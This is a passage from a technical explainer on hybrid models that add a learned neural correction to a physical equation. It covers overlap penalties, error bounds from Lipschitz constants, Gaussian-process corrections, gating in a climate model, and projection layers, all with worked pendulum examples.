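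Statisticians studied this problem before networks were trained inside solvers. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added an explicit discrepancy term when fitting a simulator's constants to measurements. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, used a simple example to show that omitting this term gives the wrong constants and too much confidence in them. Including a flexible discrepancy term made predictions correct within the range of the data, but the fit recovered the true constants only when they also supplied realistic prior information about the discrepancy. A flexible term and an adjustable constant can often explain the same measurements, so more measurements of the same kind do not separate their effects.

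### Letting training select the terms

So far, people have chosen the terms of the equation. If they do not know which terms belong in it, they can supply a library of candidates, such as θ, v, θ², θv, v², sin θ and cos θ, and add a sparsity penalty to the loss:

μ(|w₁| + … + |w_M|)

The penalty adds μ to the loss for every unit of coefficient magnitude, so a term gets a coefficient of exactly zero if it reduces the error by less than the penalty it would add. This is a standard way to obtain a short equation. The penalty also shrinks the remaining coefficients, and *OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) shows that this shrinkage invalidates the projection argument.

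Their counterexample has two terms, φ₁ and φ₂, that are orthogonal on the training states and have size 1. The true law is F = φ₁ + φ₂, so the equation could explain everything and the network should do nothing. Training minimises

|F − w₁φ₁ − w₂φ₂ − f_aug|² + λ|f_aug|² + μ(|w₁| + |w₂|)

Take λ = 1 and μ = 0.5. For any choice of coefficients, the best network output is half of what the equation leaves over, as derived above. The remaining cost for each term is

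0.5(1 − w)² + 0.5w

Its derivative, −(1 − w) + 0.5, is zero at w = 0.5, so each coefficient is 0.5 instead of 1. The network supplies half of the missing 0.5, which is 0.25 of each term, and the other 0.25 remains as error. This solution adds 0.375 per term to the loss, while the correct one, with both coefficients at 1 and no network output, adds 0.5.

A misfit of 25% would be hard to overlook, but the overlap can also occur when the fit looks perfect. Richter and Kilbertus used λ = 0.005 and μ = 0.001 for the standard hybrid in their experiments. In the two-term example, these values put each coefficient at 0.90 and the network's share at 0.10, with a misfit of only 0.0005. The overlap would not be visible in the training error, yet a tenth of the law would depend on how the network extrapolates outside the training range.

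Some methods select terms first and then refit their coefficients without a penalty, which avoids the shrinkage.

### Penalising the overlap

Richter and Kilbertus replace the penalty on the size of the correction with a penalty on its overlap with the library:

λ(⟨f_aug, φ₁⟩² + … + ⟨f_aug, φ_M⟩²)

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the average of a(x)·b(x) over the training states. The penalty is zero when the correction is orthogonal to every term in the library, regardless of the correction's size.

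They prove that, if training finds the best possible solution, the total squared overlap is at most 1/λ times the loss of the best model without a network. That model is one of the options available in training, and its overlap penalty is zero. The best hybrid's total loss, including its penalty, therefore cannot exceed that model's loss, so the penalty alone cannot either. Nobody can normally verify that training a neural network has found the best possible solution.

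In the two-term example, the library can express everything the network learns, so the overlap penalty equals the size penalty and also gives 0.5 and 0.25 at λ = 1. The overlap penalty is better at larger λ because it leaves alone whatever the library cannot express, including useful corrections that a strong size penalty would suppress. As λ grows in the example, the network's share falls to zero and the coefficients rise to 0.75. They don't reach 1 because the sparsity penalty still shrinks them, and the remaining 0.25 appears as error in the fit.

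Richter and Kilbertus tested the method on a simulated damped pendulum with three additional forces that the library could not express. They compared an equation with no network, a hybrid with the size penalty and a hybrid with the overlap penalty. The F1 score in the table measures how well the selected terms match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The errors are for predicted rates of change, relative to the size of the true signal, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of roughly 1.

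| | No network | Size penalty | Overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms in the equation | 11.4 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| F1 score | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Error under training conditions | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Error with all parameters raised by 20% | 3,400 | 790 | 2 |

The overlap penalty gave a much cleaner equation and far smaller errors on the altered pendulum. Another set of results in the paper gives 941, 218 and 2.5 for the last row, so the overlap penalty's error was between roughly 90 and 400 times smaller than the size penalty's. But an error of 2 is still larger than the signal. All three models kept the constants they had learned from the original pendulum, unlike designs in which a network infers the constants for each new system.

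The model without a network had the largest error, so that error must come from its equation. The cause is probably unnecessary quadratic terms, which are harmless within the range of the training data but grow quickly outside it. A selected equation can extrapolate as badly as a network if some of its terms are wrong.

Starting the original pendulum from states outside the training range tests extrapolation more directly, and the overlap penalty made almost no difference in this test. The errors of the forecast trajectories were 1.02 without a network, 1.07 with the size penalty and 1.01 with the overlap penalty. The overlap penalty was slightly worse than the alternatives at predicting the rates of change. Under familiar conditions, its trajectory error was about twelve times that of the size penalty. The hybrid with the overlap penalty did produce a cleaner equation, but this may be partly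 because its sparsity weight was three times as large, which by itself favours a shorter equation.

Results on other systems were mixed. The Duffing oscillator can settle in either of two resting positions. After training on motion around one of them, the hybrid with the overlap penalty had an average error of 4.9 around the other, compared with 7.5 with the size penalty, although the 7.5 varied widely between runs. The methods performed about equally on predator and prey populations. In an epidemic model, the overlap penalty nearly halved the error when infection and recovery rates changed, but nearly tripled it under training conditions. Richter and Kilbertus report that the advantage on the pendulum disappeared once they added substantial measurement noise. They describe the method as a way to keep the equation meaningful and do not promise that it improves accuracy in general.

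The penalty measures overlap only on the training states, which is its main limit for extrapolation. In the example with −kθ, the correction is 0.904θ − sin θ. Its correlation with θ is zero for angles between −1 and 1 radian, but 0.87 for angles between −2 and 2. So a correction can have zero penalty and still duplicate most of a library term on a wider range. Richter and Kilbertus have no proof that the overlap stays small even for new states drawn from the same distribution as the training states, because the network was trained on the same states used to measure the overlap.

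### A clean split and an accurate forecast

Huang tested whether models that keep the equation's share large also extrapolate better, using a pendulum with quadratic drag whose true acceleration is −sin θ − 0.4v|v|. The equation in the hybrids had a speed term in dθ/dt and a sine term for gravity, but no drag term. One hybrid penalized the size of the correction and the other did not. The table gives each model's fitted coefficients for the speed and sine terms, which should both be 1, and its mean squared forecasting error.

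| Model | Speed coefficient | Gravity coefficient | Error, familiar conditions | Error, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation without drag | – | – | 1.280 | 1.274 |
| Hybrid with penalty | 0.958 | 0.794 | 0.067 | 0.105 |
| Hybrid without penalty | 0.332 | 0.172 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| Network alone | – | – | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
| Equation with drag | 0.983 | 0.955 | 0.0046 | 0.0034 |

The penalty kept the equation's coefficients much closer to their true values, and the learned correction closely matched what the equation had left out. Without the penalty, the network modeled most of the physics that the equation was meant to cover, and the coefficients were distorted. But the hybrid trained without the penalty forecast better out of distribution than the one trained with it, and a network with no equation forecast best.

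Completing the equation helped far more than penalising the correction, reducing the out-of-distribution error by a factor of about 23 compared with the better hybrid. This result contradicts the idea that a physically sensible split automatically improves forecasts. However, the test used one simulated pendulum, with three training runs per model, and a built-in limit on the size of the corrections may have made the hybrids less accurate.

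The training method can also matter more than the split between a model's known and learned parts. Persson and colleagues compared training methods on the predator–prey hybrid described above, with both α and δ unknown. Long trajectories are hard to fit because small changes in the weights can greatly change where the trajectory ends. Multiple shooting avoids this by cutting the recording into short windows, fitting each from its own estimated starting state, and penalising jumps where the windows meet. Persson and colleagues' new method, curriculum multiple shooting, starts the same way, then gradually merges the windows until the model has to reproduce the whole recording from a single starting state.

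They trained on the first half of a noisy simulated recording and tested on the second half, repeating this from 100 random starting points. "Interpolation" below is the median error on the first half, and "extrapolation" is the median error on the second. Adam and BFGS are optimisation routines. BFGS uses estimates of the loss function's curvature to reduce the loss further.

| Training method | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
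|---|---|---|
| Adam followed by BFGS | 0.0053 | 1.52 |
| Multiple shooting | 0.0099 | 0.0251 |
| Curriculum multiple shooting | 0.010 | 0.0148 |

Of the three training methods, the one with the lowest error on the first half had about a hundred times the error of curriculum multiple shooting on the second half. Persson and colleagues inspected its trajectories and found that it had fitted the noise. All three methods trained the same model with the same known terms, so those terms did not prevent this overfitting.

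The fitted constants are further evidence that a hybrid model can predict accurately without a sensible split between the known equation and the learned correction. The true values of α and δ were 1.3 and 1.8. Curriculum multiple shooting gave medians of 1.0 and 1.45, while ordinary multiple shooting drove both towards zero, leaving the networks to model nearly all of the dynamics. Yet ordinary multiple shooting had the second-best extrapolation error. A network with no known terms extrapolated slightly better than any of the hybrids, with a median error of 0.0126 under curriculum multiple shooting.

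These errors measure extrapolation in time. A population that rises and falls in cycles can return to earlier states, so a forecast for a later date may stay within the training range as this reference defines it. The benchmark also includes two hybrids fitted to real measurements. On early COVID-19 data from the United Kingdom, curriculum multiple shooting had an extrapolation error of 0.061, compared with 24.9 for ordinary multiple shooting. On the double pendulum data, the errors were 2.45 and 17.6, respectively.

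### What holds outside the training range

The additive design guarantees only that the model's rate of change equals the specified equation plus the network's output. This holds in every state, assuming the solver follows the sum closely. The equation's terms therefore keep their form everywhere. For example, a gravity term −ω₀² sin θ remains a sine at angles absent from the training data, whatever the network outputs.

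An equation that keeps its form outside the training data is useful there only if the form is right. The approximation −0.904θ also keeps its form, but it gives an acceleration of −2.8 for a pendulum balanced upright, where the true value is zero. The constants also stay fixed after training, so any bias in them from the training data carries over to every new state.

The sum is not guaranteed to be accurate. Its error at any state is f_aug − d, where d is the discrepancy between the real system and the equation with its fitted constants. Training makes this error small at the training states. Elsewhere, f_aug depends on how the network extrapolates, which need not match d. The smallest-correction rule and the overlap penalty do not guarantee a match there either, because both are calculated only from the training states.

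Errors can also build up as the solver moves forward. Huang gives a standard bound for this. If each step adds an error of at most δ, and each step multiplies existing errors by at most L, then after h steps a forecast from the correct starting state is off by at most

δ(Lʰ − 1)/(L − 1)

for L other than 1. With δ = 0.001 and L = 1.05, the bound after 100 steps is 2.6, compared with 0.1 if errors merely add up. The bound requires δ to hold at every state the forecast might reach, and a small training error does not establish that. Keeping the sum close to the equation far from the data takes an additional mechanism that bounds the correction or switches it off.

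## Limiting the correction far from the data

The error of an additive hybrid is g − d, where g is the learned correction and d is the discrepancy. Outside the training data, a builder can limit g but not d, so a guarantee of accuracy there also needs an assumption about d.

### Capping the size

The simplest limit is saturation, as in the capped pendulum model: g = B tanh(N), where N is the network's raw output and B is the cap. The model's rate of change then stays within B of the specified equation at every state. If the discrepancy also never exceeds D, then

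|g − d| ≤ |g| + |d| ≤ B + D

The builder chooses B, but D has to come from outside the training data, for instance from a physical upper limit on the drag at the highest speed the pendulum can reach.

The equation on its own is wrong by at most D, so adding a capped correction raises the guaranteed bound on the error from D to D + B. The cap limits how much a bad correction can add to the error, but it doesn't ensure that the correction helps. Knowing the direction of the discrepancy tightens the bound. If the correction g and the discrepancy d always have the same sign, as they do when both oppose the motion, the error is at most the larger of B and D. For the capped pendulum at 5 radians per second, with B = 0.3 and D = 3.0, this lowers the bound from 3.3 to 3.0, which is the error of the frictionless equation.

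*Learning Physics from an Imperfect Ancestor* (2026) uses a cap to extend a physics-informed network to parameter values outside its original range. A low-degree polynomial, fitted inside the range, gives a first guess for the solution at the new value. Training then adjusts the guess to satisfy the governing equation, without any reference solution. Without guidance, such training often drifts to unphysical solutions that satisfy the equation well at the sampled points. The method therefore writes the adjustment as α tanh(Δb), which cannot move any of the solution's coefficients more than α from the polynomial's value. It can reach the true solution only if that solution's coefficients also lie within α of the polynomial's values, which is not guaranteed because those values are themselves extrapolated.

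### Limiting the steepness

A cap ignores how far an input lies from the data, whereas a limit on steepness takes the distance into account. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving its input by a distance s never changes its output by more than L·s. Suppose that g and d have constants L_g and L_d, and that the nearest training point to x is x₀, at distance s. Then

|g(x) − d(x)| ≤ |g(x) − g(x₀)| + |g(x₀) − d(x₀)| + |d(x₀) − d(x)| ≤ e₀ + (L_g + L_d)·s

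where e₀ is the error at x₀.

The pendulum's true friction is 0.1v + 0.1v², and the training data covers speeds up to 1 radian per second. Suppose the network's friction is 0.01 too low at 1 radian per second and rises linearly above that speed with a slope of 0.3.

| Speed | Steepest slope of the true law so far | Bound on the error | Actual error | Error of the frictionless equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
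| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.36 | 0.035 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.01 + 4 × 1.4 = 5.61 | 1.61 | 3.0 |

The bound is far above the actual error because it allows for the case where the correction and the true friction change in opposite directions. It guarantees an improvement over the frictionless equation only up to about 1.5 radians per second, although the network still improves on the equation at 5 radians per second.

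Builders can enforce L_g with *spectral normalisation*. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, and the most that this can stretch any difference between two inputs is the matrix's largest singular value, σ(W). A ReLU never stretches a difference. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is therefore at most the product of the layers' σ(W). Three layers that stretch by up to 2, 3 and 4 give a constant of at most 24. To limit the constant to a chosen γ in a network of n layers, training replaces each matrix by

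W/σ(W) · γ^(1/n)

With three layers and γ = 8, each layer can stretch a difference by at most 2.

*Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) used this method to land a small drone. Near the ground, the air from the rotors produces extra forces that standard flight equations leave out. A network learned these forces from 350 seconds of flight, and the controller subtracted the network's estimate from the thrust it requested. In landing tests, the height error fell from 0.13 metres to zero. On flights across a table, where these forces change abruptly at the edge, it fell from 0.153 to 0.027 metres.

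The controller sets the motor speeds according to the estimated force, which itself depends on the motor speeds. The controller handles this circularity by feeding its last answer back into the calculation. Shi and colleagues prove that the repeated answers settle on a single value if the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits its steepness, is small enough.

Spectral normalisation has no effect on L_d. A very small L_g does not help much either, because a network that cannot be as steep as the friction law is inside the training range will not fit the data there.

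### How errors grow over repeated steps

The bounds so far apply to a single evaluation of the model. A forecast evaluates it many times, and other systems pass data through a chain of different modules. Rocha and colleagues derive a bound for such chains. Suppose that stage k adds an error of at most ε_k and multiplies any error in its input by at most L_k. The error after stage k is then at most

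e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k·e_(k−1)

and applying this repeatedly gives

e_n ≤ ε_n + L_n·ε_(n−1) + L_n·L_(n−1)·ε_(n−2) + …

The error bound multiplies each stage's error by the Lipschitz constants of all later stages and sums the results. For three stages that each add an error of 0.01 and have constants 2, 5 and 3, the bound is 0.01 after the first stage, 0.06 after the second and 0.19 after the third. If every stage can double an error, an error of 0.0001 per stage can reach about 105 after twenty stages. An exact stage adds no error of its own, but it can still magnify errors from earlier stages. Huang's bound for repeated forecasting steps is the special case in which every stage has the same error and the same constant.

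There is a similar bound for continuous time. Let ε be the largest value of |g − d| along the true trajectory, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the model's whole rate of change, equation and correction together. Start the forecast at the correct state and write z for its distance from the truth. Two things make z grow. The model's rate of change is wrong by up to ε at the true state, and the forecast evaluates it at a slightly different state, which adds up to L·z. So z grows at a rate of at most ε + L·z, and solving this gives

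z(t) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and t = 5, the bound is about 1.47, compared with 0.05 if errors added up without growing. At t = 10 it is about 220. Reducing ε by a factor of ten extends the useful forecast only slightly, because the bound then reaches a given size about 2.3 time units later.

L is at most the sum of the equation's constant and L_g, so limiting the steepness of the correction also slows the growth of errors. But as with Huang's bound, a small training error does not establish a value for ε once the trajectory leaves the training range.

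The growth need not be exponential if something pulls the system back. In Neural Lander, the controller opposes any deviation from the intended flight path. If the error in the learned force is at most ε_m and the controller responds with strength K, the deviation settles at no more than roughly ε_m/K. But the theorem assumes that this error bound holds throughout a fixed region of states and motor speeds. Shi and colleagues support the assumption by noting that networks generalise well to unseen events from "almost the same distribution" as the training data. That argument does not cover unfamiliar flight conditions.

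### What can now be proved about a trained hybrid

Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism–AI Coupled Dynamical Systems*, combine the sources of error in a single theorem. They consider a known differential equation containing a learned function of time, and bound how far the trained model's loss lies above the best achievable loss. The bound is a sum of four terms:

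- *Approximation error* arises because a finite network cannot match every function. For a function with Lipschitz constant L₀ over a period T, a ReLU network with N straight pieces can come within L₀T/(2N).
- *Numerical error* comes from the solver's time steps. With Euler's method it shrinks in proportion to the step size.
- *Generalisation error* comes from having a limited number of noisy observations.
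- *Optimisation error* is the gap between the weights that training found and the best possible weights.

They give explicit limits for the first three terms but leave the fourth as a condition, because no general result guarantees that training finds the best weights.

The theorem covers a fixed period and a learned term that depends only on time, but a pendulum correction depends on the state. Song and colleagues prove a narrower result for state-dependent corrections. If the learned and true corrections differ by at most η throughout a region that the trajectories never leave, the trajectories differ by at most η(e^(LT) − 1)/L, where L combines the steepness of the equation with that of the correction. The result does not show that η is small where there is no data.

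In one example, an epidemic has a known recovery rate, and a network learns how the transmission rate changes over 12 time units. The theorem's constant is about 68 million for this example, so for an error of 0.01 in the transmission rate, the bound on the trajectory error is about 680,000. The bound is useless here because an error in a fraction of the population cannot exceed 1. In practice, the fitted rate was off by about 0.016 and the infected fraction by only 0.0008.

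A second result from the same example shows why guarantees for hybrids assume an accurate solver. Song and colleagues fitted the same 128 observations with Euler steps of 0.2 and of 0.0125, and the training losses differed by less than 1%. But with an accurate solver, the model trained with the coarser steps had about 62 times the squared error of the model trained with the finer steps. Its transmission rate had partly compensated for the coarse solver's errors, so they did not show up in the training loss.

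### Corrections that fade to zero

A correction can also vanish far from the data, leaving the equation by itself. A *Gaussian process* does this automatically with the usual settings. It treats the unknown correction as a random function with mean zero, and a formula called the kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. A common kernel makes the correlation exp(−s²/(2ℓ²)) for inputs a distance s apart, where ℓ is a length scale. After a single noise-free measurement y, the best estimate of the correction at distance s is

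y · exp(−s²/(2ℓ²))

This is 61% of y one length scale from the measurement, 14% at two and 1% at three. With many measurements, the estimate is a weighted sum of such terms, so it too goes to zero far from all of them. The Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation, which rises from zero at the measurement to 99% of its maximum two length scales away.

*Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (2026) fits a Gaussian process to the difference between a data centre network's measured behaviour and a model's prediction, which is usually smaller and smoother than the behaviour. The controller adds the estimated difference to the prediction and uses the Gaussian process's standard deviation as a risk budget when searching for better settings.

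Once the correction has faded, the error is the discrepancy alone, which is at most D instead of B + D. For the pendulum at 5 radians per second, the model becomes frictionless and is wrong by 3.0. The standard deviation may not reflect this error, because its maximum is an assumption. If a modeller sets the maximum to 0.2, the largest friction in the training data, the Gaussian process gives an uncertainty of 0.2 at 5 radians per second, where the actual error is fifteen times as large.

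How well the model extrapolates therefore depends mostly on the equation it returns to. *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) tested this for atomic nuclei by comparing a mean function based on a standard nuclear mass formula with means that contained no physics. The mean function was the most important part of the model in extrapolation. The best models without physics were almost as accurate, but their stated uncertainties matched their actual errors less well.

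Whether the correction returns to zero also depends on the kernel. With a periodic kernel it repeats indefinitely, and with a linear kernel it can grow without limit.

### A separate limit for each region

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, keep a network close to a trusted model M by giving it a different allowed range in each part of the input space. M can be an equation or a simulator whose workings are hidden. The method has four steps:

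1. An algorithm picks a few hundred to a few thousand representative inputs, called memories.
2. It divides the input space into cells, each containing the points that are closer to one memory than to its neighbours.
3. It runs M on sample points in each cell and records the lowest and highest outputs, Lo and Up.
4. It builds the final model as Lo + σ(N)·(Up − Lo), where N is the network's raw output and σ here is the sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1.

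Within each cell, the final output and M both always lie between Lo and Up, and M varies by at most its Lipschitz constant times the cell's width. The final model therefore differs from M by at most that product, so smaller cells give a tighter guarantee.

Setting the ranges requires no measurements of the real system, because M can be run anywhere. The guarantee can therefore extend well beyond the training data, but only over the region the builder has divided into cells of limited size. When M is a simulator, the ranges are estimates, because a finite sample can miss the true extremes.

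Sridhar and colleagues tested the wrapper on simulated cars, drones and diabetic patients. A parked car with no throttle should stay where it is, but an ordinary network predicted that it would drift. The wrapped network predicted little or no movement, and its average violation was smaller by four orders of magnitude. Training took fewer than 300 steps, versus 12,000 for a penalty-based method. The fit to the data was similar or slightly worse.

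In the diabetes test, M was a simple model in which more insulin always lowers blood glucose. The ordinary network broke this rule by up to 3.84 units. A wrapped network with 2,000 memories broke it by up to 0.18, but by only 0.0026 on average. A network kept close to a model that obeys a rule can still break the rule, because its output can move in the wrong direction within a cell's range.

Sridhar and colleagues also prove that wrapping an accurate network adds only a limited error, which shrinks as the cells get smaller. The proof assumes that the network was already accurate everywhere and that the real system stays close to M. Where the real system leaves the allowed range, the wrapper forces an error. Suppose M is the frictionless pendulum with ω₀ = 1, and one cell covers angles from 0.4 to 0.6 radians at speeds around 5 radians per second. The allowed accelerations run from −0.56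 to −0.39, but the true value in the middle of the cell is about −3.5. The wrapped model will be off by at least 2.9 there, however it is trained.

### Gates

A *gate* multiplies the correction by a weight λ between 0 and 1, which is meant to be near 1 where the correction is reliable and near 0 elsewhere. The error of the gated model is

λg − d = λ(g − d) + (1 − λ)(−d)

This is a weighted average of the full hybrid's error, g − d, and the equation's error, −d. So whatever value the gate takes, the gated model is never further from the truth than the less accurate of the hybrid and the equation. Whether it comes close to the more accurate one depends on how well λ tracks which one that is.

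Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, put a gate into ICON, a global atmosphere model. ICON's grid cells were about 158 kilometres wide, far too large to represent individual thunderstorms. Such models therefore use an approximate scheme to estimate how storms heat, moisten and mix the air in each column. ICON's conventional one is the Tiedtke scheme. The new scheme mixes its output with that of a neural network:

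output = λ · network + (1 − λ) · Tiedtke

The network learned from simulations by a different climate model, which runs a small, detailed storm simulation inside each grid column. Using the network in ICON therefore always involved some shift from the training conditions.

The network has a second set of outputs, trained to predict the error of the first set. In use, the gate ranks each predicted error against those on held-back data, from 0 (lowest) to 100 (highest). In the main version, ranks up to 10 give the network full weight, ranks above 60 give the Tiedtke scheme full weight, and λ falls linearly between them, so a rank of 35 gives an even mixture.

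Heuer and colleagues chose these thresholds from many candidates because they gave the most realistic rainfall in one-year runs. They then ran the main schemes for 20 years. The rainfall errors below are differences from observed averages at each latitude, in millimetres per day.

| Scheme | Rainfall error, 1 year | Rainfall error, 20 years | Average temperature bias, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
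| Tiedtke | 0.491 | 0.382 | +0.50 °C |
| Network alone | 0.600 | 0.459 | +1.03 °C |
| Mixed | 0.387 | 0.380 | −0.26 °C |

The mixed scheme had a clear advantage in rainfall after one year, but this almost disappeared over 20 years, as one might expect when the first year was also used to choose the thresholds. It kept a smaller average temperature bias, though the Tiedtke scheme was better on some other measures. The mixed scheme also did better than the network alone throughout.

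With the original networks, runs broke down after 1.5 to 3 years. Heuer and colleagues then retrained the networks with random noise added to their inputs, and both the mixed scheme and the network alone ran for the full 20 years, so the gate does not explain the stability. Training with noise penalises a network whose output changes sharply when its input changes slightly, so it works as a soft version of the limit on steepness.

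The weighted-average property also applies only to a single step. In some conditions, the mixed schemes produced more rain than either the Tiedtke scheme or the network alone. Heuer and colleagues point out that each scheme changes the simulated weather, and therefore the states it receives at later steps. The network run alone was also trained differently from the one in the mixture.

### When the gate itself extrapolates

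The same network produces ICON's forecast and its error prediction, so both have the same training range. Suppose a pendulum network has errors of about 0.01 at all training speeds. A second output trained to predict this error will be nearly flat over those speeds, and in a ReLU network it may stay nearly flat beyond them. At 5 radians per second, the gate would then receive a predicted error near 0.01 when the actual error was 1.6.

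The ICON runs provide some evidence of this. The network's average weight was 0.67 in ICON, but it would have been 0.35 if the mix of conditions had been the same as in its held-back data. Heuer and colleagues interpret the mismatch as a considerable shift in conditions, yet the shift made the network more confident. ICON may have produced more columns of air that are easy to predict. But Heuer and colleagues also conclude from the 20-year runs that the network's confidence may be too high because of unfamiliar inputs.

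A large predicted error can also come from either unfamiliar inputs or highly variable conditions. The network's weight was lowest in the humid tropics and over high mountains. Tropical storms vary so much that they produce large errors even when the training data includes many of them, so a low weight in the tropics does not necessarily mean that the inputs are unfamiliar. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs might be more reliable out of distribution, although harder to build.

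One way to avoid a learned gate is to calculate λ from the distance s to the nearest training point, for example

λ = max(0, 1 − s/r)

For every input at a distance of r or more from the training data, the model is exactly the specified equation. The builder has to choose r and a distance measure, but no part of the gate extrapolates.

### Distant inputs can still have known answers

Distance is a poor guide to whether the data determines an answer. Rocha and colleagues demonstrate this with the function

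sin(x² + y²)

The function depends only on the distance r from the origin and oscillates faster as r grows. The networks were trained on 1,200 points with r between 1 and 2.2, then tested at r from 2.2 to 4.

The training points cover values of u = x² + y² from 1 to 4.84, and the sine repeats whenever u increases by 2π, or about 6.28. So the function takes the same values again for u from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 17.41. The test region runs from u = 4.84 to 16, so these repeats cover 3.84 + 2.43 = 6.27 of its length of 11.16, or 56.2%. They contain 56.3% of the sampled test points. Anyone who knows the period can find the function's values at these points from the training data. The points lie in two bands, at radii from 2.70 to 3.34 and from 3.68 to 4.

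The points just outside the training data, with radii from 2.2 to 2.7, are not in these bands. As a result, a distance gate would tend to reject the points with determined answers before the others. Those points were on average 1.16 from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the others. In a random pair with one point from each group, the point with a determined answer was farther away about 69% of the time.

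Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, is another common measure of uncertainty, and it also ranked the points backwards about 67% of the time. The six networks had equally large errors on both groups, above 4 on a function that never exceeds 1, and their disagreement was about a quarter of their error. In a second test, with the target 1/r², an ensemble's disagreement at unseen radii was 9% of its error. ReLU networks trained on the same data tend to extrapolate along similar straight lines, so their predictions can be close together even when all of them are wrong.

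By contrast, a search through formulas built from a fixed set of operations found sin(x² + y²) itself. Its error on the determined points was about 10⁻¹⁶, the level of computer rounding. The search's success could also be seen from the training data, which the best formula fitted about thirty orders of magnitude better than the next best. When Rocha and colleagues removed sine from the available operations, the best formula left a clearly visible misfit.

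This success depended on noise-free data and on a set of operations that included the right ones. The 56.3% figure also assumes that the function repeats, which data from less than one period alone cannot establish, as the sine and its Taylor polynomial illustrate. Anyone who accepts the full formula can also answer the other 43.7% of the test points.

If a distance gate removes a good correction from a hybrid model, the model falls back on its equation, and its error is at most D. If an ensemble gate keeps a bad correction, the error has no limit unless the builder has also capped the correction.

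## Projecting the output onto an allowed set

A cap or a gate keeps a hybrid model close to its equation. When people instead know a condition that the correct output must meet, a *projection layer* enforces it on whatever the network produces. For example, the parts of a mixture must add up to 1, a brake can't exceed its maximum force, and a planned route may not cross a wall.

For an input x, let C(x) be the set of outputs that meet the condition. The network computes a raw output y_raw, and the layer replaces it with

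y = argmin over z in C(x) of ‖z − y_raw‖²

which is the allowed point nearest to the raw output. A raw output that is already allowed stays as it is.

### Which errors a projection removes

Suppose a mixture has two parts that must sum to 1, and the true composition is (0.7, 0.3). To find the nearest allowed point, the layer subtracts half of any excess from each output. A raw output of (0.9, 0.5) sums to 1.4, so the layer subtracts 0.2 from each number and returns the true composition. A raw output of (0.2, 0.8) already sums to 1, so the layer leaves it unchanged, although both numbers are wrong by 0.5.

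The allowed outputs here form a straight line. Any error has a part perpendicular to the line, which changes the sum, and a part along the line, which shifts material from one output to the other. Projection removes the perpendicular part and keeps the part along the line. This can make individual outputs less accurate. For example, the layer turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0.4, 0.6), which reduces the distance to the truth from 0.51 to 0.42 but raises the error of the first output from 0.1 to 0.3.

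With many outputs and few constraints, most of the error is parallel to the allowed set, so projection does not remove it. If an error is equally likely to point in any direction, enforcing one linear equation on 100 outputs removes on average 1% of the squared error, or about 0.5% of the error's size. Enforcing fifty independent equations would remove about 29% of its size.

The total distance to the truth never grows if C is convex and contains the truth. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. To prove the claim, write u for the raw output, y for its projection and t for the truth. By convexity, C contains every point y + s(t − y) with s between 0 and 1. None of these points is closer to u than y is, so

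‖y + s(t − y) − u‖² ≥ ‖y − u‖²

Expanding the left side, cancelling and dividing by s gives

2(y − u)·(t − y) + s‖t − y‖² ≥ 0

and letting s shrink to zero leaves (y − u)·(t − y) ≥ 0. Now split the raw error into the step from u to y and the step from y to t:

‖u − t‖² = ‖u − y‖² + ‖y − t‖² + 2(u − y)·(y − t)

The last term equals 2(y − u)·(t − y), so it cannot be negative. Therefore

‖y − t‖² ≤ ‖u − t‖² − ‖u − y‖²

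The further the layer moves the output, the larger the guaranteed improvement. Min and Azizan (2025) give a geometric version of the proof in *HardNet*. The triangle formed by u, y and t has an angle of at least 90 degrees at y, so the side from u to t is the longest.

The proof doesn't use the training data, so the result holds equally inside and outside the training range. The result does depend on the units, because measuring one output in millimetres instead of metres changes which allowed point is nearest.

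### When projection makes the output worse

Projection can increase the error when the allowed set is not convex. Suppose a car must pass an obstacle on either side with at least 1 metre to spare. Its sideways position relative to the obstacle must then be at most −1 or at least 1, which is not a convex set. If the right position is 1 and the network outputs −0.1, the nearest allowed position is −1, so projection increases the error from 1.1 to 2 metres. Projection would have moved an output of 0.1 to 1, the right position.

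If C contains the truth, the final error is at most twice the raw error. The layer moves the output to the nearest point in C, which is no farther away than the truth, so the move is no larger than the raw error.

Projection can also make a correct output wrong if the constraint excludes the truth. This can happen when people infer a constraint from familiar conditions and apply it under unfamiliar ones. Suppose the mixture has an unnoticed third ingredient that makes up 10% of it, so the true values are (0.6, 0.3). If the network outputs exactly these values, the layer changes them to (0.65, 0.35). For a convex set, the final error is at most the raw error plus the distance from the truth to the set. That distance can be large. Clipping the pendulum's friction at 0.3 projects it onto the interval from 0 to 0.3, but the true friction at 5 radians per second is 3.0, which is 2.7 outside the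 interval.

Real data can also violate plausible rules. In *DeepSaDe*, Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) imposed the rule that a household's expenses must stay below its income, although some households in their data had spent more. They excluded those households when measuring accuracy, because a model that obeys the rule cannot predict them correctly.

### Training through the layer

Builders usually train the network with the layer in place, so the loss depends on y and not on y_raw. The chain rule then multiplies three factors: how the loss changes with y, how y changes with y_raw, and how y_raw changes with the weights. For the two-part mixture, the middle factor is the matrix

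[ 0.5  −0.5 ]
[ −0.5  0.5 ]

If the gradient would push both outputs up together, this matrix sets it to zero, because the layer would undo that change anyway. A gradient that would raise one output and lower the other passes through unchanged.

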